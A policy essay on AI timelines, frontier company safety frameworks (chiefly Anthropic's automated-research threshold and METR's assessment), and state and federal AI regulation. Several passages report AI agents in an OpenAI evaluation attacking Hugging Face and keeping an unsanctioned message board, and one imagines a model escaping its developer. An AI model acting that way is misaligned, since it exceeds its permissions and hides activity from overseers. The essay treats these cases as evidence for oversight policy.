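The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. In the same month, it retired its main alignment goal without yet having a replacement. Companies can meet goals on time when they know roughly how to do the work, as Anthropic did with the filters, but nobody knows how to align much more capable AI.

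Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic concludes that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It may argue that its contribution to a high overall risk is small because rivals pose the same danger. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. These rules don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead, but they make it harder to do so quietly.

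Outside experts must review these reports only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and then publishes a report with significant redactions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted version and may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the mandatory review comes too late to catch a mistake in that decision.

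Finally, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
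- If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises cover the cases where delay is easiest. A company well ahead of its rivals can wait without losing its lead, and a company whose rivals are all careful can be careful too. The policy doesn't require delay in the most dangerous case, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations the promises don't cover.

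### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Karnofsky, who now considers such specific commitments a mistake, defended the change. The case for it is that a promise is useful only if keeping it makes the world safer. If Anthropic stopped for two years while two rivals continued with weaker safeguards, powerful AI would arrive at about the same time, but from less careful companies.

Critics replied that the promise was meant to be binding. Everyone knew in 2023 that AI companies competed, they argued, and a promise to stop would have meant little from the start if a company could drop it whenever stopping would hurt its business. Employees, customers and legislators could reasonably have relied on the promise.

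Both sides have a point, but the defence doesn't explain why Anthropic had to go so far. The 2024 version already had an exception for careless rivals, under which Anthropic would pause unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason not to. Now it continues unless strong evidence about its rivals gives it a reason to stop. Because companies know little about one another's unreleased models, this change in the default will often determine whether Anthropic pauses.

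The old promise also gave managers a reason to finish safeguards early, since a late safeguard would hold up a product. A roadmap goal creates less pressure, because missing it would only embarrass the company. But the old policy also gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold. The company can now admit that a risk is high without having to stop work, so it may report risks more candidly.

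### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research has changed several times. In version 3.0 it was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

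Cotra's estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) show how different the two readings are. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that pace means improving 81-fold in a year. If computing power still contributes threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, which means improving them three times as fast. Cotra assumes that better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so if only labour speeds up, researchers must work about nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about 12 times.

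By the same reasoning, doubling researchers' speed would increase overall progress by only about 20%. So if the threshold refers to productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it long before its models were improving at twice the old rate.

Since July 2026, models have crossed the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second route has three conditions:

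1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Suppose the supply of chips stopped growing, which would have slowed progress from a factor of nine a year to three, but AI kept it at nine. AI would then have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain takes two years at threefold a year. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before. That is a defensible choice for a trigger meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it would hide how much the company had come to depend on AI to do its research.

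The third condition is a forecast, and the word "expects" makes the first one partly a forecast too. Anthropic has good reason to include them, since measurements of pace lag behind events. Suppose the pace rose at a steady rate over a year to three times its old level. The year's data would show an average of only twice the old pace, when the current pace was already triple.

### METR's assessment

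METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside test of whether a company has reached such a threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

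The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
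| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure was lower when METR included other developers, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper than it was and weaken the case for a doubling at Anthropic. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the index might not compare companies fairly.

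The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make when unreleased models are counted too. Including them raises the estimate Anthropic published in the documentation for one of its Haiku models from 1.7 times to about 1.9. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble telling whether Anthropic had reached its own trigger.

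METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the pace first rose in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Lorica also notes that METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

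Readers can't check METR's reasons for attributing so much of the speed-up to AI, because Anthropic redacted them. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled how much of the speed-up was due to AI, though it would have let other experts assess the evidence.

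### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra thinks both main conditions were met. According to the public version of the assessment, progress over the past year was about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The numbers alone are less conclusive. The main estimate is slightly below two. If we read METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was at least two, even before allowing for other ways of analysing the data. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up doesn't settle the question either, because the policy doesn't require AI alone to double the pace. Cotra's conclusion still seems reasonable, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling,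 and METR saw no sign that the acceleration was about to stop.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

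Anthropic's statements moved closer to this view over time. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to mid-July. In the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

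The public statement may have been accurate, but it presented a close and uncertain call as a simple no. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic did acknowledge growing uncertainty. Its best tests of research ability were no longer informative because the models had reached the top scores. METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses in the February report, concluding in May that the report did not adequately support its verdict on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and wording. It also neglected the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it, which is what METR later found.

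In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. About two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). So the threshold did eventually trigger a response, but four months after the date when, according to METR, the models may already have crossed it. At the current rate, time horizons more than double in four months.

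The delay mattered less than it would have under the old policy, because crossing the threshold now has few automatic consequences. It makes outside review of a heavily redacted report mandatory. It also makes the first two promises about competitors apply, though probably neither would require a delay. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Anthropic could therefore hardly have clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every rival has contained the risk.

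Anthropic then did more than the policy required. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also has a waiting period before using new models internally. The company's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's steps as voluntary actions. The pause counts against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it was unwilling to pause at all. But the company can end a voluntary pause when it likes, and no published test lets outsiders judge whether it ended the pause too early.

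### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

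The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". One applies when AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its past rate. Another applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
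| Trigger for faster AI research | Twice the earlier pace, substantially because of AI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months (Critical) | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Response | Published risk analysis, with delay only in certain competitive situations | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
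| Deadline | Risk Reports every three to six months | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Review before general release, with no fixed date |
| Exception for rivals | Built into the promises | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Some measures are recommendations for the whole industry |

OpenAI's framework has the strongest response but the latest trigger. In the simple model used above, progress at five times the pace would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast and researchers to work about 80 times as fast. The model may not hold that far from present conditions, but it suggests that AI would be doing nearly all the research by then. Waiting several months to confirm the pace would use up much of the time available in a fast takeoff. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet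 the Critical threshold, possibly earlier, but that test depends on a judgment about the AI system rather than a measured pace.

Google DeepMind's trigger can take effect earlier, because "substantially" could mean 1.5 times or less, though it could equally mean three times. The company doesn't have to defend a particular number, but without one, outsiders can't show that it has ignored its trigger.

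OpenAI's policy allows the exception only if the company first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more cautious than the rival. These conditions are better than an unexplained change of policy, but they all rely on OpenAI's own judgment. A rival with the same exception could then point to OpenAI's weakened safeguards to justify lowering its own.

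None of the three companies has committed to having safeguards ready within a fixed number of months of detecting a dangerous capability. Requiring safeguards by release works for dangers that come from customers, but not for dangers from internal use or testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

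### What a better forecast would have fixed

Companies' safety commitments have failed or weakened because of ambiguous measurements, safeguards that weren't ready, and competition. Better forecasts would have helped mainly with the safeguards.

In Anthropic's case, people disagreed mostly about how fast AI had improved over the past year. Knowing exactly when superintelligence would arrive would not have settled which benchmarks to use or whether to include other companies' models. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by fixing the method in advance and letting an outside group apply it. The method would also have had to specify how to handle uncertainty, because METR's estimate would have set off the trigger if a doubling only had to fall within the 95% interval, but not if the whole interval had to be above two. A good forecast would help in judging whether acceleration will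 probably continue, as the trigger also required, but only once people agreed on how fast AI was already improving.

Forecasts matter more for safeguards that take a long time to build. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company that planned for a speed-up of 1.2 times and got 1.9 would have roughly 60% of the time it expected to prepare for a given level of capability. Better forecasts would have given companies a reason to hire security staff and start slow work earlier.

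Anthropic thinks companies at the automated research threshold will need security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop very well-resourced attackers. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security but does not promise to reach that level. A company that knew the threshold was a year away could have set a date for at least some of the remaining measures. But a forecast could not have supplied an alignment method that nobody had invented, and it would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which better checking could have found at any time.

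More accurate forecasts would probably do little to reduce competition and could make it worse. Suppose every company learned for certain that the first to automate its research in 2027 would quickly pull far ahead. Each would have more reason to fear the danger, but also to try to be first. *Tom's Hardware* reported in 2026 that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise a halt would just change who was in the lead. A better forecast would not have assured Anthropic that its rivals would do so.

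Anthropic has begun to consider the pace of AI development separately from the safety of individual models. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on pace by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). To deal with competition, such a framework would need rules that apply to several companies and a way for each to check that the others are following them.

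## Which government policies make sense whether AI arrives soon or late?

A government can set rules for every AI company in its territory at once, but it acts slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed an amended final version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about 18 months after the legislature's vote. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

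Like other plans, a government policy can depend on a forecast in four ways: it may need a long lead time, require a slow takeoff, rely on today's conditions, or cause harm if the forecast is wrong. Policies that inform governments or protect society from attacks depend fairly little on forecasts in all four ways, while policies meant to secure a lead over another country depend on them more.

### Published safety plans

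California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU AI Act also has safety rules for general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
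|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
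| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and protects unreleased model weights. The developer must also publish a report before it releases a new model. New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This makes the company's voluntary commitments legally binding, at least until it rewrites them.

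If transformative AI comes late, these laws will have taken some staff time at large companies and left a useful public record. If it comes soon, they can still help, because the leading companies already write such frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

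However, the thresholds will become outdated. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about one twenty-thousandth as many in 2035. Small companies could then build dangerous models that the law doesn't cover. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that models now improve through further training and by spending longer on each problem, so rules based only on the scale of training miss part of the progress. A threshold based on how much a company spends on AI research would probably last longer.

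The revenue threshold could fail in a fast takeoff. A well-funded company might use its best model only to automate its own research and sell almost nothing. With revenue below $500 million and no releases, it would have to notify New York of serious incidents, but not give the state a framework or a report on the model. Every three months, companies above the threshold must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries ask for the right information, but a fast takeoff could be over before the next one is due.

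The state fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A company that believed it was months from superintelligence would be very unlikely to change its plans to avoid a fine that size.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting lets governments and other companies learn from one company's failure. Little is lost if AI comes late, since ordinary failures are worth learning from too. If AI comes soon, the reporting deadline matters. California's 15-day limit would use up a sixth of a three-month takeoff, while New York's 72-hour limit would leave time to respond. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York requires the company to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours.

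New York's definition of an incident is a bigger problem than its deadline. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might therefore not qualify. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' unsanctioned message board might meet that test, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

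This leaves out many near misses, which are the most valuable incidents to report because people can learn from them before anyone is hurt. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to cover some of them without a new law. But it can't make companies report failures they haven't noticed. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its filters for dangerous requests.

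Whistleblower protection gives governments another source of information. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain safety employees who report serious dangers. Such a rule needs no new agency and works as soon as it takes effect. If AI comes late, the main drawback is the risk that someone leaks sensitive technical details, which a secure channel to the regulator would reduce. The protection would have been useful in a case like Anthropic's August risk report, where the company expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one about how much AI had sped up research.

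Whistleblower protection becomes less useful as companies automate their work. In a company with thousands of human researchers, any of them might notice something wrong and speak up. If AI does nearly all the research, few people may understand what is happening well enough to report it.

### Public testing capacity

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI and track its progress. They consider this worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from an entirely new technique, because people and institutions can adapt when the technology changes.

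New York announced such an investment in November 2026. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), a new centre at Binghamton University will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI independently. Chip Dispatch reports it has $55 million in backing. If AI comes late, the centre can still study fraud, security flaws and unreliable medical advice. Committing the researchers' time is probably a bigger sacrifice than spending the money.

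Recruiting researchers who already work at universities in the state should be quicker than building an agency from nothing. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after the governor first signed the RAISE Act, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, about six weeks before it takes effect.

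Government testers also need access to models before release because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. The RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish and report, not to let the state examine unreleased models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic only because the company agreed. A government that wants its testers to be useful in 2027 should probably negotiate access first and then hire more staff.

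### Secure weights and stronger defences

Protecting model weights is valuable on any timeline. If AI comes late, stronger security will have cost money and slowed some research, but it will also have protected companies' trade secrets. A law can require a company to describe its security within months, as New York's does, but stopping the best-equipped attackers may take years of work on buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Governments therefore have to start well before they know whether they need that level of security. They could set deadlines for specific improvements and have their own security agencies try to break in.

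Defences against cyber and biological attacks work whichever AI model an attacker uses. Software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used programs. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor wastewater for new pathogens and stockpile protective masks. Much of this would be worth paying for even if AI progress stopped, because criminals already attack computers and pandemics also arise naturally.

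Some of these defences can be ready in months. Others, such as replacing old software in hospitals or building vaccine factories, take years. None of these defences relies on AI companies keeping their promises or on alignment succeeding. But they would probably delay a hostile superintelligence only briefly, since it could look for weaknesses nobody had thought to protect.

### Planning for when prevention fails

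AI companies' safety policies focus on prevention, such as testing models and restricting their use. Mengesha finds that they largely neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model that escaped from its developer but couldn't improve itself might be running on several cloud providers' computers while each company waited for another to act.

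Mengesha attributes this neglect to incentives, since whoever prepares bears the cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because that strengthens their position with regulators and rivals.

Other fields have emergency arrangements that AI lacks. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. In the United States, a designated agency leads the response for each sector of critical infrastructure. Countries built this cooperation over decades, often after disasters, but may not get as much practice with AI.

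Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

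People can disagree about how likely an escape is and still say what they would do about it. The registry might also help organisations cooperate despite uncertainty. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes, because they no longer expected others to do their part. Seeing each other's plans could make organisations somewhat more confident that others will do theirs.

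Nobody has tried the registry, and a company might file a good plan and then ignore it. A modest version, with emergency contacts and joint exercises, could start within weeks, but bonds would probably require legislation. Mengesha still expects most of the reduction in existential risk to come from prevention, which the registry would supplement.

### Measures that rely on a forecast

Chip export controls start to work quickly, which makes them attractive if AI arrives soon. Ord worries that they will backfire if it arrives late, by pushing China to build its own chip industry. He writes in *Broad Timelines* that the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. He adds that China may also have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would deprive the West of its largest source of chips and make China's own chip industry an even greater advantage.

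Supporters of the controls can reply that China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, years before the current controls, so it would have built much of that industry anyway. Restrictions on chipmaking machines also make the industry harder to build. The dispute is largely about how much of China's progress the controls caused, which nobody can measure directly.

Suppose the controls do one unit of good if transformative AI arrives before 2035 and half a unit of harm if it arrives later. They are worthwhile if the chance of arrival before 2035 is more than one in three. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the chance must be more than one in two. In that case, the controls are not worthwhile on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, but they are on Kokotajlo's, which is much earlier. Waiting to see who is right doesn't solve the problem, because even if the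 United States lifted the controls in 2032, China would have little reason to close its factories and rely on American suppliers again.

A national AI project relies even more on early arrival. The government would build the most advanced AI itself or take charge of the companies doing so. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project might provide better security than private companies and end the race between them. But if AI came late, the government might have spent heavily on techniques that were obsolete by then, and if AI came in 2027, the project might hardly have begun.

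A national project would also concentrate power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against measures that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few people, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Taylor estimates that American dominance is about three times as likely to lead to an extreme concentration of power if AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in 2045. A national project could therefore do the most political harm if AI arrives soon, which is also when the case for it is strongest.

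Some proposals in Congress rely on a forecast less openly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At the current pace, time horizons would grow a thousandfold in that period. The preemption could cover the whole takeoff if AI comes soon, though it would be only a short delay if AI comes in the 2040s.

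Whether federal law should replace state law depends mostly on what the federal law contains. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law could offer more protection than the state laws it replaced, provided the federal duties took effect before the state laws were overridden. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but sees a chance of a federal standard.

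Institutions that take years to build, such as a new international agency or an unemployment system that could cope with mass layoffs, might be extremely valuable if AI arrives in 2040 but useless if it arrives in 2027. Unlike export controls, building them does little lasting harm if the forecast is wrong, so it is usually worth starting as long as it doesn't occupy the few officials who could be working on something more urgent.

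### How governments should decide

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies by what should trigger them. Security measures should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities, without waiting for widespread use, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs and wages, but the systems that provide it take years to build, so governments have to prepare them beforehand.

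Policies that make sense whether AI arrives soon or late account for the harm of preparing too early. Strict rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back open-source development and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A government that considers only the possibility of catastrophe can also justify almost any precaution.

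Sarma and colleagues advise the US government to support AI research, computing infrastructure and talent continuously, whatever it believes about timelines. This recommendation depends more on forecasts than they suggest. It makes sense if the aim is to keep an American lead. But if transformative AI could arrive soon and escape human control, faster progress would leave less time to prevent this. Supporting AI research therefore makes sense regardless of timelines only to someone who thinks faster progress is good in every scenario.

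Xavier offers a framework for public bodies, such as ministries and courts, that is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates. A public body would monitor what AI can do, sort its uses by risk and by how easily people could reverse a mistake, and decide what would trigger tighter controls. It would also combine several safeguards, redesign staff roles around AI, and review the arrangements every three or six months. For example, a benefits office might let AI draft letters with little supervision but require a person to approve any decision to stop a payment. The framework combines earlier work, and nobody has tested it.

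Xavier disagrees with Sarma and colleagues about tripwires. Xavier wants controls to tighten automatically when AI reaches a specified capability or causes a certain pattern of incidents. Sarma's group recommends triggers for reconsidering plans but warns against committing to a particular response. They observe that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without prompting dramatic changes in policy.

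That history can also support Xavier's position, since governments may have done little partly because nothing obliged them to act. The better choice depends on takeoff speed and on how easily a government can undo its response. An automatic requirement for a human check is easy to remove if it proves unnecessary, and it takes effect even if officials are slow. An automatic shutdown of an AI system that a hospital relies on could do serious harm, so somebody should review the shutdown first unless the danger is immediate.

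### People who reject the framing

Some researchers think governments shouldn't plan around the arrival of AGI or superintelligence at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it.

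Narayanan and Kapoor argue for placing defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, but email filters and secure logins can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies and could be affected by their mistakes.

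Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues go further in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026). They call the expectation that AGI will arrive soon baseless and think any rational estimate of the risk that AGI destroys humanity should be minuscule. They argue mainly that nobody knows how to build AGI, so there is little reason to expect the machines people build to work it out. Progress could also stall for lack of better chips, data or theories of the mind. They worry more that the race to build AGI will hasten catastrophic climate change, because they expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra energy it needs.

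Their point about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt any particular date, but it doesn't justify giving AI a minuscule probability of arriving soon, because we can be close to building something without yet knowing how. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades, so people's failure to find a method is weak evidence that AI will fail too.

The two sides also read the Hugging Face attack differently. Many people who fear a takeover see it as a sign of what more capable models might do. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible. They write that the company trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision. Both readings support requiring companies to report such incidents and supervise dangerous tests. Hattiangadi and colleagues' reading is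 an especially strong reason to make companies pay for the damage.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about a vague and distant future with AGI attract investment because nobody can check them, and that they help private companies present democratic regulation as obsolete. This is a fair warning about companies that cite AGI to win subsidies or exemptions, but it poorly describes the many people who expect superintelligence soon and therefore want much stricter regulation.

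People who disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive support many of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, reporting of AI failures, whistleblower protection and better defences, which they consider helpful whatever the future of AI. Jurkovic, who expects superintelligence within a few years, also wants outside groups to measure AI progress and investigate incidents. A legislator could vote for most of these measures without deciding whose forecast is right.

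Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open releases, which let anyone download a model's weights, though they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. People worried about AI takeover instead want companies to guard the weights of powerful models. Weight security is useful across many arrival dates, but it only makes sense if the most powerful models should stay closed.

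The underlying disagreement is about whether society could recover from a serious failure. Resilience relies on people suffering some harm, learning from it and strengthening their defences. That is a sensible way to deal with fraud and most cyberattacks, but it offers little protection against a takeover that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

### Are these measures too weak?

A cheap measure can be worth its cost in every scenario and still achieve very little in the worst one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI comes soon and takeoff is fast, and all the measures above together reduce it to 27%. That reduction would be well worth the cost, but few people would accept the remaining risk. The measures would be a no-regret policy but not a robust plan, which would have to do acceptably well in that scenario too.

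Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, don't let the state stop a company from building a dangerous model, and a company can weaken its own safety framework as long as it publishes the change. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but the company could still use the model for its own research in California.

Defenders can reply that transparency makes stronger action possible. Legislators are more likely to act if they learn from an incident report that a company has lost control of its models. However, New York took about 18 months to go from a vote to a working law, and a fast takeoff could be over by then. In that scenario, information helps only if somebody already has the power to act on it.

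Governments can create that power before they need it. The Senate draft would do this by letting Washington block unsafe models. If AI came late, the unused power would do little harm. But a government could abuse it to favour one company or punish another. Companies should therefore be able to challenge decisions in court, and the power could lapse unless legislators renew it every few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated control applies here too, though a temporary power with judicial review is much less dangerous than a national monopoly on advanced AI.

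A power to block releases would not cover a company that used an unreleased model to automate its research. To cover that case, a government would need authority over how and how fast companies develop AI.

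## Does slowing AI development reduce dependence on forecasts?

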